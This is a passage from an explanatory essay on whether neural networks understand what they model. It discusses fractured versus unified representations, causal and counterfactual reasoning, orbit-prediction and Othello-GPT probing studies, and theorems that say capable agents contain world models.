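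The researchers also varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, one weight opens the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorts the whole picture with no obvious meaning. The published examples are a selection, but the researchers released the results for all the weights.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured and entangled. A representation is fractured if it encodes a single concept in disconnected pieces that do the same job in different places. For example, a fractured tree program might have separate code for the left and right boughs, so that correcting the angle on one side left the other side wrong. A representation is entangled if things that should vary independently affect one another. In an entangled tree program, widening the angle of the boughs might also change the colour of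 the trunk. The opposite is a unified, factored representation, which encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate.

Individual units may be the wrong things to look at. If an autoencoder's numbers each mix angle and ratio, adding and subtracting them can separate the two, and the trained skull network could be tidy in a similar hidden way. Kumar and colleagues also looked at combinations of units that account for most of the variation, and changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, while the Picbreeder skull kept varying in meaningful ways. These results make a hidden order less likely, though they don't rule out every possible rearrangement.

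I think a bigger problem is that the two networks had very different histories. Picbreeder's visitors kept choosing pictures whose offspring interested them, which favoured networks where small changes produce attractive variations. The trained network received a single picture and no information about how skulls vary, so it isn't surprising that only one network has a weight that opens the mouth. The comparison proves that identical outputs can come from very different organisation, but it is weak evidence about networks trained on millions of pictures. Evolution alone may not produce better organisation. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the same evolutionary algorithm, when given a Picbreeder image as a fixed target, produced more bloated networks than the originals.

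Kumar and colleagues cite inconsistent behaviour to suggest that large models have the same fault. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but failed every time with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 solved both versions. In 2025, GPT-4o's image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. These are a handful of trials on models that are now old, and the generator may have failed on the ape's hand because it is a rarer subject. Kumar and colleagues also point out that a later model's success might only hide the fracture. If so, neither success nor failure can settle whether the representation is unified, and researchers have to look inside the model.

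Some evidence about internal structure is more favourable to trained networks. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) hypothesises that transformers keep separate predictions about the independent parts of a process, each in its own subspace. Ten parts with three possible states each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint states, but ten separate lists of probabilities require only 20 free numbers.

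Gradient descent can also produce tidier networks if the training rewards tidiness. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained one network to compress the internal activity of another, which was itself trained to be easy to compress as well as accurate. A network that drew a Picbreeder butterfly developed more regular internal patterns when this compression training was added, while its picture hardly changed.

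The same method had a large effect on a small transformer learning division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic with remainders. Such networks often memorise their training problems and only much later learn to solve new ones, which is called grokking. The fastest version reached 99 per cent accuracy on new problems in about a twelfth as many training steps as a transformer with only the standard penalty on large weights. This count excludes the computation used by the additional network. The result suggests that regular internal structure can help a network answer new problems correctly.

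### Whether fractured understanding is still understanding

Kumar and colleagues call the trained skull an "imposter" and deny that its network understands what it draws. Freeborn is more lenient, holding that deep learning systems can meet the four conditions for understanding and still fall short of the scientific ideal. Freeborn's fractured understanding hypothesis describes three shortcomings: the system's internal variables don't correspond to the target's natural variables, the system doesn't explicitly derive the target's behaviour from something more basic, and its competence comes from many locally reliable pieces instead of a few reusable principles.

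One of Freeborn's demonstrations, which introduces how networks fit curves, also gives a good picture of this. The target is an artificial landscape with a height of

```
h(x, y)  =  0.5 · cos x · cos y
            + 2 · exp(−(x² + y²) / 1.5)
            − exp(−((x − 1.5)² + (y − 1.5)²) / 0.5)
```

The first term makes gentle waves, the second a hill and the third a crater. Freeborn trained a network with about 700 weights on 262,144 points in and around this landscape. The surface it learned closely resembles the original but consists of many flat pieces joined at their edges.

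The network is far smaller than a table of its training points, so it has captured some real structure. But anyone with the formula can double the height of the hill by changing the 2 to a 4. In the network, that change would probably require adjusting many weights, because no single weight is likely to represent the hill's height. Far outside the training region, the network's outputs would differ from the formula's, because the formula's waves continue forever, while a network built from flat pieces eventually continues in straight lines. Within the region, the network's understanding of the landscape's height could be quite good by Freeborn's standard, even though it doesn't represent the hill and crater separately.

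This disagreement with Kumar and colleagues is partly about the word "understand". By a lenient standard, the trained skull network understands where the skull's colours go but little about how skulls can vary. That seems more accurate than saying it understands nothing about skulls, particularly as nobody trained it on variations.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, distinguishes three tiers of understanding that researchers can look for inside a model. The lowest is conceptual understanding, which a model has when one internal feature (a direction in the space of its activity) connects the many ways a thing can appear. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, contains a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images. Its strongest responses are all to that bridge, and when researchers amplified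 it, the model turned conversations on any subject towards the bridge.

The middle tier is understanding of the state of the world, in which the model connects features into particular facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and tracks changes. The top tier is principled understanding, in which the model stops relying on a collection of memorised facts and uses a "circuit", an internal mechanism that connects them. Grokking is one of the main pieces of evidence for this tier. Beckmann and Queloz cite work in which a network's internal complexity rises while it memorises examples, then falls just as it begins to solve new ones, which suggests that it has replaced many stored answers with a simpler method.

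The highest tier doesn't necessarily replace the others. Beckmann and Queloz write that language models often have "parallel mechanisms", which make their understanding very different from ours. Kumar and colleagues mention a possible example, in which Claude added 36 and 59 partly with the rough rule that a number near 40 plus a number near 50 is about 92. A person who had mastered addition would normally use one procedure. But several rough mechanisms can be reliable together, so finding them doesn't show that the model has no principle at all.

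The tree models don't reach these tiers in order. A good classifier may have a feature that responds to oaks, firs and children's drawings of trees, which would count as conceptual understanding. The estimator may have no such feature, because it never had to distinguish trees from anything else, yet it represents the state of a particular tree in more detail than the classifier does. The principle is in the generator's rule, so the estimator alone doesn't reach the highest tier.

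### Where equal outputs come apart

Someone who judges understanding by behaviour alone could argue that internal elegance is a matter of taste. The skull is correct at every point, the arithmetic is right, and an untidy mechanism may just be hard for people to read. People's brains aren't tidy either, as far as anyone can tell, and we judge a student's understanding by what she says and does. The usual counterexample is Block's machine, which answers from stored replies, but nobody could build it, so it tells us little about how to judge systems that exist.

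The reply from Kumar and colleagues is that organisation affects what a system can learn next. This can be tested, and a very small example shows how. Two programs compute the absolute value of x:

```
program A:   y  =  k · ( max(0, x) + max(0, −x) )
program B:   y  =  k₁ · max(0, x)  +  k₂ · max(0, −x)
```

With all the constants set to 1, programs A and B give the same output for every number. If we then train both only on positive numbers, with 0.9x as the desired output, program A's single constant falls to 0.9, so its answer for −1 also falls from 1 to 0.9. In program B only k₁ changes, and the answer for −1 stays at 1, because program B, unlike program A, treats positive and negative numbers as two separate regularities.

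Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, performed a similar experiment with real networks. Some were hand-built to compute absolute values in a unified way, and others learned the function by gradient descent. They trained all the networks on positive numbers only, moving the slope in small steps from 1 to 0.25 and back. After 20 rounds, they measured the error on negative numbers. The hand-built networks had lost little accuracy, and the others much more.

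They then repeated the procedure with the Picbreeder skull, a butterfly and an apple, training on only part of each picture. For the skull, that part was the mouth, which gradually opened and closed. After 30 cycles, the Picbreeder network still drew the rest of the face properly. The ordinarily trained network's face had degraded, even though Lehman and Stanley had searched for the network designs and training settings that made the ordinary networks forget least.

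Some of the targets came from varying a weight in the Picbreeder network itself, which could have given it an unfair advantage. To check this, the researchers had an image-editing model produce new versions of the skull with an open mouth or a smaller nose. The Picbreeder network still forgot less, although not every edited target worked equally well. Adding spare units to the Picbreeder network increased forgetting, presumably because training used them to make local corrections that didn't fit the rest.

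The advantage disappeared when the new task broke the regularity. When the researchers painted an X on one side of the skull, all the networks forgot badly. In the numerical experiment, training towards a saw-tooth wave made the hand-built networks forget more than the others. Even a change of slope caused some forgetting when made in a single jump. A unified representation therefore helps when a change fits its regularities but can otherwise be a handicap.

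Measuring error after the return to the original task also tests entanglement more directly than fracture. Program B would pass this test even though it is fractured, with a separate constant for each side, because training would move k₁ to 0.25 and back to 1 without changing k₂. Distinguishing it from program A, the unified program, requires a check halfway through, when only program A has changed both sides. The ordinary networks' forgetting suggests that their two sides were entangled as well as separately encoded. Lehman and Stanley also co-wrote the skull comparison and the work on tidier training, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

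*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes how two representations can agree on everything we observe but disagree once we intervene. Someone who judges by behaviour can accept this and count a system's response to further training as behaviour too. I think that is right, and it removes much of the dispute. Internal organisation then matters because it determines how a system will respond to changes that nobody has yet tried, and looking inside can be quicker than trying them all. A disorderly picture of a network's units is a reason to test its response to such changes, but it can't replace those tests.

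Two tree generators that draw identical trees for all 108,000 settings show which tests would be useful. One applies the toy rule. The other stores a separate formula, in terms of the angle and the ratio, for each of the 4,095 segments that a tree of depth 12 can have. At depth 13, the first produces 8,191 segments, but the second has no formulas for the new ones. Making every left-hand branch green takes a small change to the first generator's rule but 2,047 separate changes to the second generator.

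A learning test would train both generators on a few pictures in which some left-hand branches are green, then check the colour of the other branches. If training adjusts the first generator's rule, all the left-hand branches turn green, including those the pictures never showed. The second generator changes only the branches it has examples of. The first response is better if the species' left and right branches differ, while the second is better if those few branches were green because moss had grown on them.

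## Answering causal and counterfactual questions

The last candidate for P is a grasp of causes, which a system would show by correctly answering questions about what would happen, or would have happened, if something had been different. One causal question is whether a tree's branches are green because of its species or because of moss, which may not be possible to tell from a picture.

The philosopher James Woodward made such questions central to his account of explanation in *Making Things Happen* (2003). On his view, a generalisation explains an outcome only if we can use it to work out how the outcome would have differed under other conditions. He means conditions produced by interventions, which alter one thing and affect the outcome only through it. For testing the effect of light on a tree, putting up a screen is a better intervention than felling a neighbouring tree, because felling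 also removes roots that compete for water.

### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels, each of which needs information that the level below doesn't supply:

1. **Association** concerns what one observation indicates about another. Among trees with a neighbour on the left, how many have a sparse left side? Pearl writes this as P(sparse | neighbour).
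2. **Intervention** concerns what happens when somebody changes something. How many trees would have a sparse left side if foresters planted a neighbour beside every one? This is P(sparse | do(neighbour)).
3. **Counterfactuals** concern a particular case that has already turned out one way. This tree grew in the open and has a full left side. What would it look like if a neighbour had shaded it?

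Questions about association and intervention can have quite different answers. Suppose half of the trees in a region stand in a valley and half on a hill, where wind thins their left sides.

| | Trees with a neighbour | Sparse, if there is a neighbour | Sparse, if there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valley | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| Hill | 20% | 90% | 50% |

Most trees with neighbours are in the valley, so looking at them gives a different average from planting neighbours everywhere:

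```
trees seen with a neighbour:       0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9  =  0.66
trees seen without one:            0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5  =  0.44

every tree given a neighbour:      0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9  =  0.75
every neighbour removed:           0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5  =  0.35
```

The observed difference is 22 percentage points, but the effect of a neighbour is 40 points. A network that learned only from whether each tree had a neighbour should use 0.66 and 0.44 for new photographs from the same region, but it would give a forester the wrong advice about planting.

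Knowing the result of every intervention is not enough to answer counterfactual questions either. Suppose experiments show that 60 per cent of buds sprout in the light and 30 per cent in the shade, and that one particular bud sprouted in the light. The chance that it would also have sprouted in the shade depends on an assumption that the experiments cannot settle. If shade can prevent a bud from sprouting but never cause it to sprout, the chance is 50 per cent, because half of the buds that sprout in the light would also have sprouted in the shade. If a bud's behaviour in the shade is unrelated to its behaviour in the light, the chance is 30 per cent.

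In a simulation, this choice is whether to reuse the same random numbers. The simulation might draw a number between 0 and 1 for each bud and let the bud sprout if the number is below 0.6 in the light or 0.3 in the shade. Rerunning the tree in the shade with the same numbers gives the first answer, and drawing new numbers gives the second.

### One picture, two programs

A small change turns the toy drawing rule into a simple growth simulation:

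```
A → F[+A][−A]     if the bud gets enough light
A → A             otherwise
```

If a tree grows in the open and every bud gets enough light, ten rewrites produce the same 1,023 segments as before. The two programs then draw identical pictures, so comparing the pictures gives no reason to prefer either program.

Suppose a neighbour shades the tree's left bough as soon as the bough's first segment has grown. In the simulation, the buds on that bough stop dividing, so the bough remains a single segment instead of growing to 511, and the whole tree has 513. The drawing rule can't predict this effect because it has no variable for light. Its user could delete most of the left bough by hand, but would first have to learn from another source what shade does. Adding a parameter for the density of the left side wouldn't help, because the user would still have to know what density a neighbour produces.

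The estimator and its generator can at least redraw the picture with a different angle or depth. This counts in their favour by Woodward's criterion if the target of understanding is the drawing. But changing the angle in the program is an intervention on a picture, and a real tree may respond differently. When gardeners tie a fruit tree's branches down towards the horizontal, the tree often grows vigorous new shoots from their upper sides, whereas the program draws the same number of twigs at a wider angle.

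A simulation with a variable called "light" answers a question about shade correctly only if its answer is true of real trees. In a rival simulation, a shaded bud might produce a long, thin shoot that bends towards the light. The two simulations would draw the same tree in the open but very different trees beside a neighbour. Choosing between them requires observations of shaded trees, and preferably an experiment that uses screens to create the shade, since trees already growing in shade may also differ from others in soil or wind.

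The *DeepTree* system grows a tree node by node, and Zhou and colleagues report that its networks can capture how the tree responds to its surroundings, such as a nearby obstacle. *DeepTree* can therefore answer a question that the toy rule cannot represent. But it learned from simulated trees, so its answer may not be true of a real beech beside a wall.

### Whether compression finds causes

If a short description has to exploit the structure of the data, it might exploit causal structure too. Liang, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2025) develop this idea in *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* for data from several environments that share most of their mechanisms.

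Suppose a forester visits ten woods and sorts the trees in each into four levels of light and four levels of twig density. The woods differ in how much light their trees get, but a given amount of light has the same effect everywhere. A program can store the results for each wood as two tables. The first gives how common each level of light is, which takes 3 numbers because the fourth follows from the others. The second gives how common each twig density is at each level of light, which takes 4 × 3 = 12 numbers. Only the first table changes from wood to wood. The program could instead store how common each twig density is, and how common each level of light is at each density. Those tables are the same size, but in general both change from wood to wood.

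| | One wood | Ten woods |
|---|---|---|
| From light to twigs | 3 + 12 = 15 | 10 × 3 + 12 = 42 |
| From twigs to light | 3 + 12 = 15 | 10 × (3 + 12) = 150 |

With ten woods, the shorter description runs from cause to effect, because the program stores the effect of light once and reuses it. With one wood, the two descriptions are equally long, so compression gives no reason to prefer either direction. This agrees with a standard result, cited by Liang and colleagues, that data can't distinguish "X causes Y" from "Y causes X" without restrictions on the kinds of probability involved or information about which variables somebody intervened on.

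Liang and colleagues prove for certain coding schemes that storing mechanisms separately takes less space than storing one large table, and that reusing a few mechanisms takes less space than choosing a new one for each environment. They also offer a weaker definition of causation, which describes the shortest program rather than the woods themselves. Under this definition, X "algorithmically causes" Y if that program contains a step of the form "if X has this value, then Y has that one" and no step in the opposite direction.

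Their experiments use small artificial data sets. In one, the distribution of X varied across ten environments with ten samples each, while its effect on Y stayed the same. The researchers assumed that X causes Y and asked only how many distributions of X the program should store. Choosing the program that best fitted the data gave the true number or sometimes more. Taking the program's length into account as well gave simpler models, and the number of stored distributions rose with the sample size.

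The other experiment allowed both directions and had five environments with ten samples each, in which Y was a multiple of X plus noise. Some settings recur, so describing all five environments takes 8 different numbers in the true direction. The reverse description takes 11, calculated from the published settings. A single environment takes 3 numbers either way. The shortest total description used fewer numbers than the true process, because ten samples per environment are too few to justify every distinction. With unlimited data, the program's length becomes negligible beside that of the data, and the preference for one direction disappears.

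Compression can also favour the wrong causal direction. Suppose all the trees come from one forest, and the forester fills some samples with bushy trees and others with sparse ones. Trees of a given bushiness then have the same mix of light levels in every sample, but the proportions of bushy and sparse trees vary. The shorter description therefore goes from twigs to light, even though growing more twigs doesn't give a tree more light.

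Liang and colleagues place their proposal on the first of Pearl's levels and consider randomised experiments more convincing where they are available. They are mainly interested in cases such as language models, whose training text isn't labelled with who intervened on what. They suggest that a model trained on much of the internet may have to learn reusable mechanisms to compress it. Internet text also describes many experiments, so a language model could learn what shade does to trees from a forestry manual, without inferring it from patterns of light and twigs.

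### Orbits with and without forces

Researchers can test for causal structure more directly in a domain whose laws they already know. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Given the planets' positions at regular intervals, it learned to predict the next ones. On new systems its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average). A hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of that from assuming each planet stays where it is.

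The researchers then asked whether the network had learned anything like Newton's account of the orbits. To test this, they gave it a small amount of further training on a new task. In one test, it received the true gravitational force at 1 per cent of the points along the orbits in our solar system and had to predict the force at the others, which it did badly.

A larger test used about 10,000 simulated systems and a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of predictions, and none was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), so distance had no effect. As a check, Vafa and colleagues gave the true positions, velocities and masses to a simple method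 that copies the answers of the most similar known cases. The search then recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

The formulas are the most memorable result, but they are probably less informative than the poor predictions. This kind of search returns a formula even when the predictions are mostly noise. Noise will produce a different formula each time, so the different formulas don't show that the network contains five laws of gravity.

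Asking for forces is also a problem because, when a star is much heavier than its planet, the orbit contains almost no information about the planet's mass, which the force depends on. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by rescaling the forces in the solar system test and supplying two true values from every orbit in the larger test. A network trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses did no better.

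They also tried three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on five solar systems. For each system, a model saw 450 positions and 10 values of the force, and had to supply the remaining values. Most results were poor. All three models could presumably have stated Newton's law, but the prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces, so the models first had to recognise that it applied. Newer models might well do better.

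*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the transformer's failure to its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 numbered bins, and the network began with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, a simple formula could recover the coordinates from the network's codes for the bins with an R² of only about 0.86. A network that represents positions so roughly will have difficulty computing distances, let alone forces.

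Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use. To see what it had computed, they fitted linear probes, which estimate a quantity as a weighted sum of the network's intermediate values. The table shows the approximate R² of the best probes.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
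|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given a long history of positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler might have done. Given only two positions, it computes a force very close to Newton's. The network with the long history predicted orbits more accurately, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its greater resistance to noise. If we ranked the two networks by the accuracy of their predictions, the one without an accurate force would therefore come first.

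This is good evidence that a transformer can represent forces, but the restriction to two positions does much of the work. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

```
r(t + Δt)  ≈  2·r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)·Δt²
```

where a is the acceleration. The two known positions supply everything except the last term, so a network that predicts accurately from them has to compute something close to the acceleration. The researchers knew from Newton that two positions would be enough.

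Every star in their data also had the same mass, so the trained network has no variable for mass and can't predict how a planet would move around a star four times as heavy. In this respect, the "Newtonian" network resembles the drawing rule without light.

A probe can also find a quantity that a network makes little use of. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, added various kinds of physical structure to predictive networks and found that a more accurate readout of a physical quantity did not automatically improve long-run predictions of motion. Structure clearly helped when it was used to calculate the motion itself. In one comparison, two networks were each given two images of a swinging pendulum and forecast the next 400 steps. One repeatedly predicted features of the next image. The other estimated the pendulum's position and speed once, then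 calculated the motion from a learned energy function whose slope gives the acceleration. The typical error in the angle was 0.88 radians for the first and 0.22 for the second. For a pendulum that gradually slows down, the errors were 1.13 and 0.04. Here too, people supplied the form of the equations, and the networks learned the functions that go into them.

### Editing the board inside a network

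Changing a quantity inside a network and watching the output tests more directly whether the network uses that quantity. The best-known experiments of this kind involve Othello, a two-player board game. A player must place a disc so that a line of the opponent's discs is trapped between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Suppose it is Black's turn and one row begins with an empty square, a white disc and a black disc. Black may play on the empty square. If the white disc were black, this row would no longer allow the move.

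In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves. It never saw a board or the rules, but it learned to predict legal moves. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, it could also do this in parts of the game missing from its training data, so it can't simply have memorised whole games.

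The researchers trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's intermediate values. They then adjusted those values until the probes' output showed a board that differed by one disc, and compared the predicted moves before and after the change. The new predictions matched the altered board rather than the one the moves had produced. This intervention shows that the internal board affects the output. It also gives the network's answer to the question of which moves would be legal if one disc were different, although someone has to pose that question by editing the network.

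The early probes were fairly complicated, so they might have been working out the board themselves rather than reading it from the network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) largely removed this doubt. It showed that a linear probe works if it labels each disc "mine" or "yours" for the player to move, instead of black or white, and that adding a fixed list of numbers to the network's intermediate values is enough to change how it represents a square. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that these probes are more than 99 per cent accurate from the end of the fourth layer onwards.

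Even when a probe can read the board from the network, the network may not use the board to choose its moves. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports that deeper versions of the network do use it, while shallow versions do not. A probe alone might have suggested that both understood the board.

Vafa and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with their own Othello networks. They gave every board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, trained a network briefly on 100 labelled examples, and examined its answers for other sequences of moves. If the network bases its answers on the board, two sequences that lead to the same board should get the same answer, and sequences that lead to different boards should often get different ones. The transformer scored 0.70 on the first test and 0.62 on the second, where 1 is perfect. An untrained transformer of the same design scored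 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not improved performance on either test. The trained network was especially likely to give two boards the same answer if they allowed the same next moves.

However, learning arbitrary labels is an unusual task, and the same network did well on more natural ones. When it had to learn which player had more discs, it reached 95.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.4 per cent for the untrained version. It had evidently learned something useful about the board from its earlier training.

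The two sets of results are compatible. Editing a network's internal board shows that the network uses it to predict moves, the task it trained on. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network relies on the board when it learns something else. We would expect a botanist who understood the effect of shade to apply it to new questions, such as where to plant a hedge. A network that uses a causal variable for only one task therefore has a more limited kind of understanding.

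### What a capable agent must contain

Some researchers have tried to prove that sufficiently capable systems must contain a model of their world, however they became capable. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that chooses actions to pursue goals. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of up to n steps, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. The "world model" is the set of probabilities P that a given action in a given state leads to each next state.

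The proof uses the agent's choices to recover these probabilities. Imagine a pruning robot in a garden where each cut has a 30 per cent chance of producing a new shoot. Somebody offers it a goal that it can satisfy in two ways: it makes 100 cuts and gets either at most r shoots or more than r, but it has to commit itself to one of these at the start. A good robot will choose "more than r" when r is 10 and "at most r" when r is 50. The value at which it switches will be close to 30, which reveals the probability. Nobody needs to look inside the robot. Richens and colleagues show that the error in a probability recovered from such choices is limited:

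```
| estimated P − true P |   ≤   √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

For an agent with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error in an estimated probability is at most about 0.075 when the true probability is 0.5. When the true probability is 0.01, the limit is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability. A capable agent may therefore have no accurate information about rare events. The limit shrinks as the agent handles longer goals, and in experiments the actual error shrank similarly, even for agents that didn't fully meet the theorem's conditions.

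Long goals are essential. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for the next step, its choices put no useful limit on the probabilities. Such an agent needs to pick the action with the better chance, but it doesn't need to represent how good that chance is.

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its world, that it makes no random choices, and that the world's probabilities never change. Cifuentes (2026) removes the first two assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* and proves a similar result for somewhat less general agents. The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other. This is true of a board that players can reset, but not of an old oak, which no action will turn back into a sapling. Richens and Tom Everitt had published a related theorem about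 robustness in 2024, which shows that an agent must have learned an approximately correct causal model of its environment if its decisions remain nearly optimal under a large enough range of changes to that environment.

These agents must contain information about the effects of actions, which belongs to Pearl's second level. That information doesn't determine counterfactuals, as the example of the buds that sprout in light and shade shows. The 2025 theorem also applies to any system that makes good enough choices, however it makes them. An enormous lookup table with a suitable action for every goal and every history would satisfy the conditions, and the same procedure would recover the probabilities from it. The agents therefore "contain" this information only in the weak sense that it can be recovered from their choices.

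Neither the classifier nor the estimator meets the conditions, because neither chooses actions to reach a goal. A gardening robot that could reliably shape trees into any of a wide range of forms would come much closer. Good choices over many steps would be evidence that it had information about how trees respond to cutting and shade, even if it could not draw or name a tree.
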